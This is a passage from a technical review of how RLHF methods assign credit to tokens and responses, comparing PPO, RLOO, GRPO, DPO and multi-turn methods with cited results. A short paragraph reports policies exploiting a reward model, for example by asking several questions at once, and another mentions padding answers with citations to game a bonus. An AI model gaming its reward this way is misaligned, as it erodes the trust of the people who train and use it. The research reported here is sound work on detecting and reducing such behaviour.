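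Standard RLHF mixes the two views. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as "an interesting contradiction": developers learn the reward as in a bandit, then use PPO to optimise the policy one token at a time. To fit a single score into a token-level algorithm, they add it to the reward for the last token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

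Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$. Every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty.

PPO then uses its value function to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the outcome minus the value function's prediction just before that token. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines what PPO uses as the outcome. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual final reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses the value function's prediction just after the token.

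Suppose the response "Canberra", full stop, end marker receives a score of 1.0. The value function predicts 0.5 from the prompt, 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.9 after the full stop. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are as follows:

| Token | PPO, $\lambda = 0$ | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | One advantage per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full stop | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
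| End marker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last column subtracts the prediction from the prompt, 0.5, and gives the result to every token.

Despite the apparent contradiction, both versions optimise the same objective at $\lambda = 1$. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising it means raising theirs. Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the preceding text changes how noisy the update is but not its average. At lower values of $\lambda$, errors in the value function can also push the average update in the wrong direction. At any $\lambda$, the value function learns from the same whole-response scores and adds no human judgements about individual tokens.

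### One advantage for each response

If the reward arrives only at the end, the token-level machinery may be unnecessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made this argument and returned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Its update is the average of

$$\big(R(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty. The baseline $b$ reduces noise, and in its simplest form it is the average reward so far in training.

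REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) writes several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would have these advantages:

| Reward | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
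| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

A Bradley-Terry reward model is well suited to comparing responses to the same prompt, because any offset it adds to the rewards of all responses to that prompt cancels. PPO's value function, however, has to learn that offset.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is riskier. Rewards of 1.004, 1.002, 1.001 and 1.001 would give the same GRPO advantages as in the table, although such small differences may be noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that this division can give uninformative groups too much weight, especially when rewards are continuous, as preference scores are. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division.

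These methods also save memory. PPO may need four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. RLOO and GRPO don't need the value function. *PS-PPO* (2026) lists memory use, computation and sensitivity to errors in the value function as reasons for the move to such methods.

### Experiments with learned preference scores

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used the same reward model for every method that needed one, then used GPT-4 to compare each method's outputs with reference responses from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

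| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in every column. The token-level policy gradient, which also uses a learned value function but with $\lambda = 1$ and without PPO's limits on each update, came within 0.3 to 3.0 points of REINFORCE. Most of PPO's shortfall therefore comes from something other than treating each token as an action.

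A failed PPO run probably also contributed to the large gap on Llama, where PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the success of the simpler methods to the starting model. A language model that has already learned to answer questions puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the updates are less noisy than when a policy starts from random weights. In their PPO runs, lower values of $\lambda$ gave lower rewards, and PPO's limit on changes in probability affected less than 5% of the loss. They did not use human judges or study overoptimisation, so the results do not show which method exploits a reward model's errors more.

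### Longer answers and better value functions

More recent comparisons mostly use mathematics problems, where the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer instead of from a learned preference score. The problem of spreading one reward over many tokens is the same.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPPO* that GRPO works because it treats a long chain of reasoning as one action. Their method does this explicitly. Its value function takes the prompt as its only input and predicts the chance of a correct answer. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, the actual result minus that prediction, so the method needs only one response per prompt.

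Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, kept token-level advantages and looked for faults in the value function. They cut responses off at intermediate points and had the policy complete each partial response at least 128 times. The share of correct completions often changed sharply from one point in a response to another, while the value function's predictions stayed nearly flat.

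Part of the cause is the training target. With $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, the value function tries to predict the same final reward $R$ at every token. If its predictions are $v_t$ with mean $\bar{v}$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_t)$$

The last term, the variance of the predictions, penalises any variation within a response, even when the actual chance of success changes. Neighbouring tokens also have nearly identical contexts, so training on all of them repeats similar updates. Li and colleagues instead trained the value function only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with an extra point near the end of long responses.

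| Source | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The figures are average accuracies on mathematics tests, and the two papers used different tests and models. Wang and colleagues base their case for the one-action view largely on PPO's poor results. Li and colleagues' results weaken that case, because PPO overtook GRPO once its value function was better trained. The one-action method still has a practical advantage in speed. Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster, because GRPO needed eight responses per prompt.

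### Why the amount of sampling matters

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a value function is worth its cost. They describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the right direction:

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction. The batch size $B$ is the number of sampled attempts, $\nu$ measures noise, and $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would give. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but can't raise $c$. A value function tends to lower both $\nu$ and $c$, so it should help most with small batches.

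Longer tasks are noisier. For a simulated running robot, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200 actions. If $c$ is 1 and $\nu$ is 4,032, a batch of 1,000 attempts gives a cosine of about 0.45, and a batch of 16,000 gives about 0.89.

The language-model results followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On tasks where an agent types commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

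The amount of computing needed changed in the same way. For the agents, PPO with batches of 128 used 91 GPU-hours to match GRPO with batches of 512, which used 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO needed 18–29% less computing than PPO for the same result.

The agent results come from one training run per setting. The value functions also received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions and grading tests, which preference data usually doesn't include. PPO's advantage could therefore be smaller when the reward is a learned preference score.

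### When a response changes what comes next

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg but doesn't say whether they want the yolk soft or hard. Answering "six minutes" satisfies the half of users who want it soft. Asking "Soft or hard?" would let the assistant satisfy nearly everyone on the next turn. But a labeller who sees only these two replies may choose the one that contains an answer.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use the example of clarifying questions to argue that labellers should compare complete conversations, because a reply's quality depends on what the user says next and how the assistant uses it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the reward so that it can depend on the customer's next message. For example, whether a reply led to a sale becomes known only after that message arrives.

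Using the conversation so far as the prompt solves only part of the problem. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of training only on the last turn, with earlier turns taken from a dataset. This leads to a mismatch called covariate shift, because the policy learns to continue conversations that another model wrote but in use has to continue its own, including its own mistakes.

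The formula for the best policy also changes, because applying it to whole conversations would raise the probability of helpful user messages, which the policy doesn't control. At each turn, Gao and colleagues instead replace the immediate reward with $Q(s, y)$, the expected final reward if the assistant gives reply $y$ in conversation $s$ and then continues with its current policy. Each reply is still one action but no longer ends the episode.

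### Multi-turn preference experiments

Lang and colleagues tested conversation-level preferences with a simulated teacher and student. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, wrote example lessons in which the teacher didn't know how the student preferred to learn, such as through discussion. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models to play both roles, then trained the teacher further.

In the single-turn version, the labelling model compared two replies at the same point in a lesson and judged their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the multi-turn version, it compared complete lessons. Both versions fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model. Another method, MTPO-τ, trained the teacher to win comparisons against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

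Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 lessons for each comparison:

| Comparison | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF beats starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF beats starting model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |

The last figure is a range because the paper gives 95.1% in one direction and 6.9% in the other, which don't add up to 100%.

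The third row is the fairest test of the bandit view, since MTPO-τ also changes the preference model. Multi-turn training had a small advantage for the smaller teacher and a large one for the larger teacher. With a different judge, Flan-T5 XL, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60% of the time, but it beat the starting model 79% of the time, compared with 84% for single-turn RLHF.

Lang and colleagues also tried continuing the conversation from both replies before labelling them. Multi-turn RLHF still beat this version 59% of the time. They suggest that such labels become outdated as the teacher changes, because the labels reflect how an earlier version of the teacher would have continued. The students were simulated and the judge was a language model, so the experiment did not measure success with human students or by human standards.

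Gao and colleagues tested a method called REFUEL, which collects fresh conversations throughout training. It picks a random turn, has the current policy $\pi_t$ write two replies, and continues both conversations to the end. It then fits the new policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) \approx r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y')$$

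The constant $\eta$ controls the size of the change. The left side has the same form as DPO's implied reward gap, and the normalising term cancels for the same reason. The right side compares final outcomes, so a clarifying question can earn credit for a better answer two turns later. The reward model scores only complete conversations.

In these tests, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters simulated the user, and GPT-4 was the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL did better in later turns than versions trained with DPO or another single-turn method, and it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model on long dialogues.

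*ICPO* (2026) reports a related problem with single-turn training on verifiable rewards. The trained models became overconfident in multi-turn mathematics conversations, and early attempts at an answer were the least likely to be correct.

A policy trained on its own conversations can still learn to exploit the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policy continued its own dialogues with a simulated user and received the average score of its replies as its reward. Some of its exploits, such as asking several questions at once, had also appeared in single-turn training.

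When a language model acts as an agent, one advantage can cover several responses. In Wei and colleagues' computer tasks, an attempt averaged 26 to 30 turns, and GRPO gave every action in it the same advantage. This is valid because the policy generates each attempt afresh and the reward comes after all the consequences of the attempt's actions. The computer's replies add noise but don't bias the update. However, a command that solved the task gets the same credit as a useless one in the same attempt.

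## What the one-action view leaves out about token-by-token generation

The tokens in a response share credit just as the commands in an agent's attempt do. Describing generation one token at a time helps distinguish what a single score captures from what it loses.

### Generation as a series of decisions

In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, repeating this until the episode ends. Rafailov and colleagues describe text generation as such a process, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition involves no chance, so choosing "six" after "Boil it for" always leads to "Boil it for six". The episode finishes when the end marker is chosen.

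Let $s_t$ be the state just before the $t$-th token. If every token has its own reward, $r(s_t, y_t)$, the Bradley-Terry model compares the totals of the two responses:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^w, y_t^w) - \sum_t r(s_t^l, y_t^l)\Big)$$

Christiano and colleagues used rewards of this kind for simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips lasting one to two seconds. The network scored each step of a clip, and the difference between the clips' total scores predicted which one a person would choose. Every step counted equally, which amounts to assuming people don't care when in the clip something happens. During policy training, the agent received the network's reward at every step.

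Language model developers usually score only the finished response, and PPO adds that score to the last token's reward. The formula above then becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Putting the whole score on the last token doesn't limit which preferences the model can express, because the final state contains the whole response. A robot's final observation may not show what happened a second earlier, so summing rewards over all the steps can capture preferences that scoring only the final observation would miss.

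### Both views have the same best policy

The one-action and token-by-token views allow the same policies, because any distribution over finite responses factors into next-token probabilities. This holds despite the objection by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, that a one-action (bandit) policy assigns probabilities to whole responses and so misses how a language model writes. Both views also give each policy the same value, because the token rewards add up to the response's score. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write out the KL penalty as a sum over tokens in the same way.

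The token view finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Define the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s, a) + V(s'))/\beta}$$

where $s'$ is the state after appending token $a$, and a finished response has a value of zero. The best policy then chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s))/\beta}$$

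Multiplying these probabilities over a response cancels every intermediate value, because each appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is the closed-form policy for whole responses, with $e^{V(x)/\beta}$ in place of $Z(x)$.

Suppose responses have two tokens, each either a or b. The reference policy chooses uniformly, $\beta$ is 1, and the scores are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb.

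| Response | Score | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Whole-response probability | Token-by-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 1.847 | 53.4% | 0.607 × 0.881 = 53.4% |
| ab | 0 | 0.250 | 7.2% | 0.607 × 0.119 = 7.2% |
| ba | 1 | 0.680 | 19.7% | 0.393 × 0.500 = 19.7% |
| bb | 1 | 0.680 | 19.7% | 0.393 × 0.500 = 19.7% |

The whole-response column is each weight divided by the total, 3.456. The last column uses the values after the first token, which are $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^0) = 1.43$ after $a$ and 1 after $b$. The best policy therefore chooses $a$ first with probability $\frac{\tfrac12 e^{1.43}}{\tfrac12 e^{1.43} + \tfrac12 e^{1}} = 0.61$.

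Under the reference policy, both first tokens lead to an average score of 1. The best policy is still more likely to choose a, because it can then give more probability to the response that scores 2. The score for aa does not rate the first token separately, yet the optimum gives that token the right probability.

Xie and colleagues point out that this response-by-response match fails when transitions are random rather than deterministic, and they consider DPO's loss unsuitable for such problems without changes. Random transitions occur, for example, when a user replies or a computer returns output in the middle of an episode.

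### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

A developer can't tell from a single score how much each token contributed to it. Suppose a response consists of three tokens, "Canberra", a full stop and an end marker, and has a total reward of 1. One reward function might assign the tokens (1, 0, 0), rewarding "Canberra" as soon as it appears. Another might assign (0, 0, 1), giving the reward at the end marker if the response named the right city. If the two functions give the same total for every response, they predict the same choices, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them. At most, the comparisons determine the differences between the totals of responses to the same prompt.

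The general pattern is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define new rewards

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Summed over a complete response, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels in every comparison. In the Canberra example, potentials of 0, −1, −1 and 0 at the four successive states change the token rewards from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1).

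The converse also holds for text. Suppose two token-reward functions assign each response the same total reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, so we can define $\Phi$ for that text as the accumulated difference between the two functions. Every alternative token-reward function that the preference data leave open therefore differs from the original only by potential-based shaping.

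Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can change it, and they traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to such additions. If a developer added 0.1 points for each cited source, a policy could raise its score by padding its answer with citations. With a potential-based bonus, those points would cancel out by the end of the response.

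DPO's log-ratios are one member of this family of equivalent rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the response aa, this gives 0.19 for the first token and 0.57 for the second. Placing the whole score on the last token gives 0 and 2. The totals differ by 1.24, which is the value of the prompt, and both versions lead to the same best policy. A display that colours tokens by such rewards therefore depends on the choice of potential as well as the labellers' preferences.

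This ambiguity is smaller for the robot clips because Christiano and colleagues' robot reward depended only on the current observation and action, and their clips could start anywhere. A clip that began one step later would omit the first reward and so help to distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (0, 0, 1). In preference datasets for text, by contrast, every response runs from the prompt to the end marker.

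Comparisons of text responses leave the per-step reward less ambiguous, in one respect, than comparisons of equal-length clips. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the comparison when two clips have the same length, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues had to normalise their rewards. Text responses vary in length, so adding 0.01 per token would give a 200-token response one point more than a 100-token one, and that might not fit the labellers' choices.

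### The same push for every token

Although equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy, they can differ greatly in how quickly a policy learns. With one advantage $A$ per response, the update for that response is

$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If a response scores better than expected, training makes every token in it more likely, including the ones that made it worse. These errors in credit average out over many responses, since a token that has no effect on the score appears in good and bad responses alike, but until then they add noise to training.

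The noise in the update grows with the length of the response. Given the text so far, $g_t$ averages to zero over the tokens that the policy might choose. The contributions from tokens that don't affect the score are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. If only one token in a response affects the score, the useful part of the update stays the same size however long the response is, while the variance from the other tokens grows in proportion to their number. A response ten times as long then needs about ten times as many samples for an equally reliable update.

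Wei and colleagues' simulated robot showed this kind of growth. Language models have an advantage here because many of their tokens are nearly certain. When a policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, the squared gradient with respect to their logits (the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities) averages 0.5. When the probabilities are 99% and 1%, it averages 0.02. The number of uncertain tokens in a response therefore matters more than its length, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation of why simple methods work on a well-trained starting model.

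Training could remove most of this noise by giving an advantage of zero to the tokens that didn't matter, but a single final score doesn't identify them. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore call that score a "low-bandwidth signal" in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They expect better-placed rewards to make learning easier but, in line with the shaping theorem, not to change the optimum.

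### Scores for unfinished text

The reward model's training loss contains only finished responses, so a network could give any score to a partial response such as "Boil it for" without changing the loss. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) states this as a theorem. Without meaningful scores for partial responses, a token's reward can't be computed simply as the change in score when the token appears.

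The theorem says what the loss permits. What a trained network does with partial text is a separate matter, because its weights also serve finished responses and some of what it learned carries over. The measurements are mixed:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *TreeBoN* (2024) | Scores after each sentence, 100 prompts | Large fluctuations; a low partial score could precede a very high final one |
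| *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) | Telling correct from incorrect mathematics solutions at successive points | Generally better with more text, but with sharp drops |
| *InCo-DPO* (2025) | First 100 tokens against the full response | Correlation of 0.81 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) | Successive blocks of tokens against the full response, 50 prompts | Correlation of 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three |

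The high correlations probably overstate how useful partial scores are. Some of the responses in *InCo-DPO* had fewer than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical. The first three blocks also overlap with the finished response much more than the first block does.

Differences between prompts can also raise the correlation. If the scores of partial and finished responses to a prompt include the same arbitrary offset, they will correlate across prompts even when the model is poor at comparing two beginnings of an answer. If such offsets made up half the variance of both scores, a correlation of 0.62 within prompts would produce 0.81 overall.

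How accurately a reward model scores a partial response depends on where the text stops. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that reward models remain accurate on semantically complete segments, and suggests that their scores there approximate the average final score if the base model continues. This is plausible, since a text that stops at the end of a sentence resembles a short finished response. However, a segment's score can still differ from that average. For example, "There are three things to consider." is useless as a complete response, but the base model may go on to write an excellent one from it.

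Developers can also train on partial responses. One method in *A Critical Look* cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and gives each part the label of the full response. If the cut comes after "Boil it for", the two egg answers become identical text with opposite labels. The network must give both copies the same score, which is correct because neither contains an error yet. With enough data, the score of a partial response reflects how often responses that begin that way win.

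Inherited labels are noisiest for short beginnings, which end before the decisive words. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) gives short beginnings less weight and removes examples where the partial scores favour one response and the final scores favour the other. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also discards responses that started badly and ended well.

### A mistake followed by a recovery

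Two five-sentence answers can have the same total reward even if only one contains an error. In the first, four sentences are worth 1 point each and the middle one contains an error worth −2. In the second, every sentence is worth 0.4. Both total 2, so a reward model that had learned the totals perfectly would score them the same. With one advantage per response, training raises or lowers the probability of the error as much as that of the good sentences around it.

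Other responses can help to separate good steps from bad ones. If the same error turns up in many answers, those answers will score lower on average. But *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that when labels cover only the outcome, one can detect a bad step only through its effect on outcomes. That effect shrinks as the model gets better at recovering from mistakes.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a correct step and 70% of the time after a wrong one. A researcher would need about 290 responses of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the wrong step cut the success rate to 40%, about 20 of each would be enough. With a label on the step, one response would be enough. The paper also defines an intermediate option that labels every $k$-th step, which takes less work than labelling them all.

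### Whether a token has a reward of its own

There is a good case that individual tokens have no true reward, although calling all these things losses seems to assume that they do and that whole-response labels fail to record it. People judge whole answers, and it is hard to say what the word "not" is worth in "Do not give aspirin to young children" outside that sentence. *A Critical Look* notes that annotators struggle to compare unfinished texts, and Koo and colleagues add that detailed annotation is expensive and produces high disagreement. On this view, the only meaningful quantity before the end of a response is the value of the text so far, meaning the score the finished response is expected to get.

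A token's credit, or advantage, can be defined as the value of the partial response after the token minus the value before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes this approach to mathematics problems, interpreting the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the solution so far.

This definition makes a step's credit depend on the policy that continues the text as well as on the step itself. Suppose a solution has a 95% chance of success before a wrong step. If the policy usually corrects its mistakes, the chance may fall only to 90%, giving the step a credit of −0.05. If the policy rarely corrects them, the chance might fall to 30%, and the same step would get a credit of −0.65.

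Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, despite this dependence, the advantages of any policy, good or bad, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. In text generation, the advantages along a response add up to its final score minus the value of the prompt, so using them as step rewards is again potential-based shaping.

Using the values themselves as rewards can favour the worse response. In the two-token example, suppose ba and bb score 1.8 instead of 1, aa and ab still score 2 and 0, and there is no KL penalty. Under random continuation, the expected score is 1 after a first token of a and 1.8 after b. Adding the values after each token gives 1 + 2 = 3 for aa and 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 for ba, so a policy trained on these rewards would choose ba even though aa scores higher. This happens because the sum counts the benefit of a good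 first token twice, once in each value. The advantages add up to 0.6 for aa and 0.4 for ba, which is the right order.

For most chat responses, whole-response labels lose efficiency, but they don't discard true token rewards, because people don't have a separate reward in mind for each token. This argument is weaker when part of a response can be judged on its own. For example, a wrong step in a proof is wrong even if the author corrects it later, and an insult remains insulting even if the paragraph ends politely.

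In mathematics, people can judge the individual steps of a solution, and their labels help train reward models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, and the step labels worked significantly better at every amount of data. The step labels in this comparison came from a large model that had learned from human step labels. Jia and colleagues point out that step labels can also correct a solution that goes wrong in the middle but still reaches the right answer, since such an error may barely change the probability of final success.

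### How many more labels whole-response feedback needs

Zhong and colleagues show that, in theory, token-level scores can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner must try. The learner searches for the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$, where a response's score is its log-probability under an ideal policy. If it sees only whole-response scores, it may have to try all $A^H$ responses. If it also sees each token's share of the score, $A^{\min\{\xi+1, H\}}$ tries are enough, where $\xi$ is small when the ideal policy strongly favours some response. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, responses of 20 tokens and $\xi = 2$, that is 1,000 tries instead of $10^{20}$.

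The saving comes from ruling out many responses at once. A text's log-probability can only fall as the text gets longer, so once a beginning is too unlikely, the learner can drop every response that starts that way. But the result assumes that the learner sees the true token rewards, which preference data never contain. It also assumes that the learner, unlike a reward model, can't generalise from one response to a similar one.

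Jia and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about learning from a fixed dataset. Whole-trajectory labels need at most polynomially more data than step labels, meaning more by some power of the number of steps. Errors in the learned step rewards could cancel in the totals, for example if the first step is scored 1 point too high and the next 1 point too low. But such errors show up in the totals when many trajectories reach the same middle state by different routes. An error that shifts every route equally does not show up, but it is harmless because it is only a change of potential.

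This reasoning offers little reassurance for text, where each state contains its whole history, so responses that begin differently never reach the same state. The proof relies on a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy does. If the new policy gives each token of some response a probability of 0.9 and the data-collecting policy gave it 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 for one token but about 3,300 for 20 tokens.

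Jia et al. and Xie et al. both acknowledge that, for token-by-token generation, covering states is no easier than covering whole responses. Step labels have the same poor coverage, so the theorem still gives similar guarantees for the two kinds of feedback, but both guarantees may be too weak to use. Measures of coverage that account for how a network generalises could be less pessimistic.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine the gap more exactly. Suppose each trajectory has $H$ steps, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the data have good coverage. If each trajectory has one label for its total reward, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The corresponding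 lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For a task with 20 steps, the difference is a factor of about 20, ignoring constants.

A rough calculation gives the same fourth power of $H$. A label for the total reward can range over an interval of length $H$, so its variance can be on the order of $H^2$. To keep the combined error below $\varepsilon$, the learner must know each step's reward to within about $\varepsilon/H$. Averaging labels this noisy to that precision takes about $H^2 / (\varepsilon/H)^2 = H^4/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Ren and Xie's hardest case has only two actions per step and no randomness in its transitions, so the fourth power comes from combining $H$ rewards into one label.

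Their upper bound for pairwise preferences grows with $H$ in the same way, but it also contains constants from the Bradley-Terry model. Such constants can be large. Jia and colleagues' bound contains a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward, so raising $V$ from 2 to 3 multiplies this factor by 7.4.

These results assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. Ren and Xie show that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps when success requires every step to be right. Their example works like a lock with $H$ switches that opens only if all are in the correct position. A learner told only whether the lock opened needs at least $2^{H-2}$ random attempts to guarantee an expected shortfall below 1/8, which is 262,144 attempts for 20 switches. Feedback on each switch would reveal the combination in one attempt.

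A long proof or program can resemble this lock if its only label is pass or fail. Real training is easier for two reasons. A pretrained model doesn't choose tokens at random, so some of its attempts succeed from the start. And a person who compares two failed proofs can prefer the one with a single error to the one with ten, which gives the learner information that a pass-or-fail label would not.

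## Recovering token-level credit from whole-response preferences

Most preference datasets record only which complete response someone chose. Several methods are designed to infer credit for individual tokens from those choices, without new labels. They can move parts of the learned score to earlier tokens, which may help a policy learn faster, but they can't recover what a labeller thought of a particular word.

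How much token-level credit helps depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a method adds a potential to PPO's rewards, so that a promising opening earns 0.4 points immediately and the rest of the response earns 0.4 less. An accurate value function would lower its prediction for the rest of the response by 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 1, every token's advantage would then stay the same. Any gain has to come from a lower $\lambda$ or from a value function that predicts the final score badly.

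### Log-probability ratios

A policy trained with DPO provides a reward for each token as a by-product, because the log-ratio that serves as its reward for a whole response is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Rafailov and colleagues treat each term as the reward for one token. At the optimum, these rewards differ from the original rewards only by potential-based shaping.

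Many sets of token rewards are compatible with the same whole-response scores, but only one set of log-ratios is. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so a given set of response scores has a single best policy, and that policy determines every ratio. In the earlier example with two-token responses, aa scored 2, ab scored 0 and the other two scored 1. For ab, the best policy gives the first token a reward of 0.19 and the second token, where the response went wrong, a reward of −1.43.

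Real datasets cover few of the possible responses, so a trained model only approximates these values. The values are also easy to misread, because a slightly negative reward is normal for an ordinary token. Averaged over the tokens that the reference policy would choose, the reward equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is never positive. This also explains why DPO makes the chosen responses less likely on average after developers fine-tune the reference policy on them, as they often do.

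Rafailov and colleagues examined the token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model that summarised Reddit posts. In one post, an employer had offered the writer 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The model gave low rewards to the tokens in both errors, while the rewards for the rest of the summary stayed similar. Each reward is relative to the reference policy's probability for the token, so the low rewards reflect more than the general rarity of such a salary. But the paper shows only selected examples and doesn't measure how often the model finds errors.

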